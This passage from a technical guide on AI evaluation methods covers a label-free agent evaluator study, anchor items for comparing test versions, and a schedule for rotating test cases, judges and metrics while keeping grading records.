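Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, tried to do without labels. Their evaluator uses tools to inspect what an agent produced, for example by reading the cells of a workbook, and a fixed reviewer decides whether a proposed evaluator gives better-supported findings. On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, the method completed 37.0%, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt. It completed 35.4% with a fixed evaluator and 34.3% without active inspection, so changing the evaluator and inspecting the output each seem to help a little. Collecting evidence from the environment made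 up for part of the missing ground truth, as the method's result fell between those of an adaptation of the Red Queen method with its labelled set removed (33.7%) and a search guided by the benchmark's true scores (42.6%).

### Comparing scores from different versions

An evaluator can keep scores comparable by repeating some cases, called *anchor items*, in each version of the test. Suppose a test has 100 anchors and 100 other cases, and the evaluator replaces the other cases in the spring:

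| | Anchors | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| Spring | 80% | 72% | 76% |

The total fell by eight points, but the score on the anchors didn't change, so the new cases are probably harder. The best estimate of the system's improvement is zero. The system could also have gotten worse at something that only the new cases test. If the winter version is still available, running it on the spring cases would show which explanation is right. A score of about 72% would mean the cases are harder, and a score of 88% would mean the system got worse.

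An unchanged anchor score is also only an estimate. If the two versions differ on ten of the 100 anchors, the margin of error on the change is about six points in either direction. With 1,000 anchors and the same rate of disagreement, it would be about two points.

Suppose the anchor score rises from 80% to 90% while the score on fresh cases of equal difficulty falls from 80% to 74%. The system has probably fitted the anchors, which are the cases most exposed to this because they stay in use the longest. This conclusion depends on the two groups being equally difficult, which the evaluator can't establish from the tested system's score. A simple way to make groups about equally difficult on average is to collect and label 600 cases at once, divide them at random into three groups, use one as anchors and seal the other two until later.

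Gradually replacing the anchors limits fitting to them but adds uncertainty to comparisons between versions. If each link between two versions has an independent margin of error of two points, a comparison across nine links has a margin of about six. Koretz and Béguin describe the same trade-off in schools, where very similar questions make tests easier to compare from year to year but also easier to coach for.

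Anchors can't correct for a new judge unless both judges mark the same answers, so the evaluator should save each version's outputs and have the new judge mark them too. For a new metric, the evaluator can calculate both the old and new metrics for at least one version and start a new trend line. Using the ratio of the two metrics to join the trend lines would assume that the ratio stays constant as systems change, and rotation is supposed to stop developers from exploiting that assumption.

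### A rotation schedule

This schedule would suit a team that releases a new version each month. The intervals are a matter of judgement, and a test that developers query every day needs replacing more often.

| When | What to replace | What to keep fixed | How to connect the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | A quarter of the ordinary cases, and all the audit items | Anchors, judges, metric | Run the previous version on the new cases |
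| Every six months | A third of the anchors | Judges, metric, other anchors | Run one version on both the old and new anchors |
| At planned checkpoints, if a rival judge does better on independent labels | One judge | Cases, metric | Re-mark saved outputs, and discard the old judge's scores from any comparison |
| Every year, or sooner if the score improves while real outcomes get worse | The metric or its weights | Cases, judges | Report both metrics for at least one version |

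Evaluators can find the cause of a jump in the score more easily if they change only one thing at a time, whether the test cases, the judge or the metric. A supplier's update to a judge model also counts as a change of judge. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for law exams, cites updates that shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. It also distinguishes improving how a judge applies a standard from changing the weights so that the judge's scores match people's. Changing the weights alters the standard, so the person responsible for the evaluation should approve the change.

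*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends saving the grader version, rubric version, threshold, output and human label with each reviewed verdict. The evaluator can then recalculate old scores after a change. The labelled set used to choose between judges follows the same retirement rules as any other held-out set.
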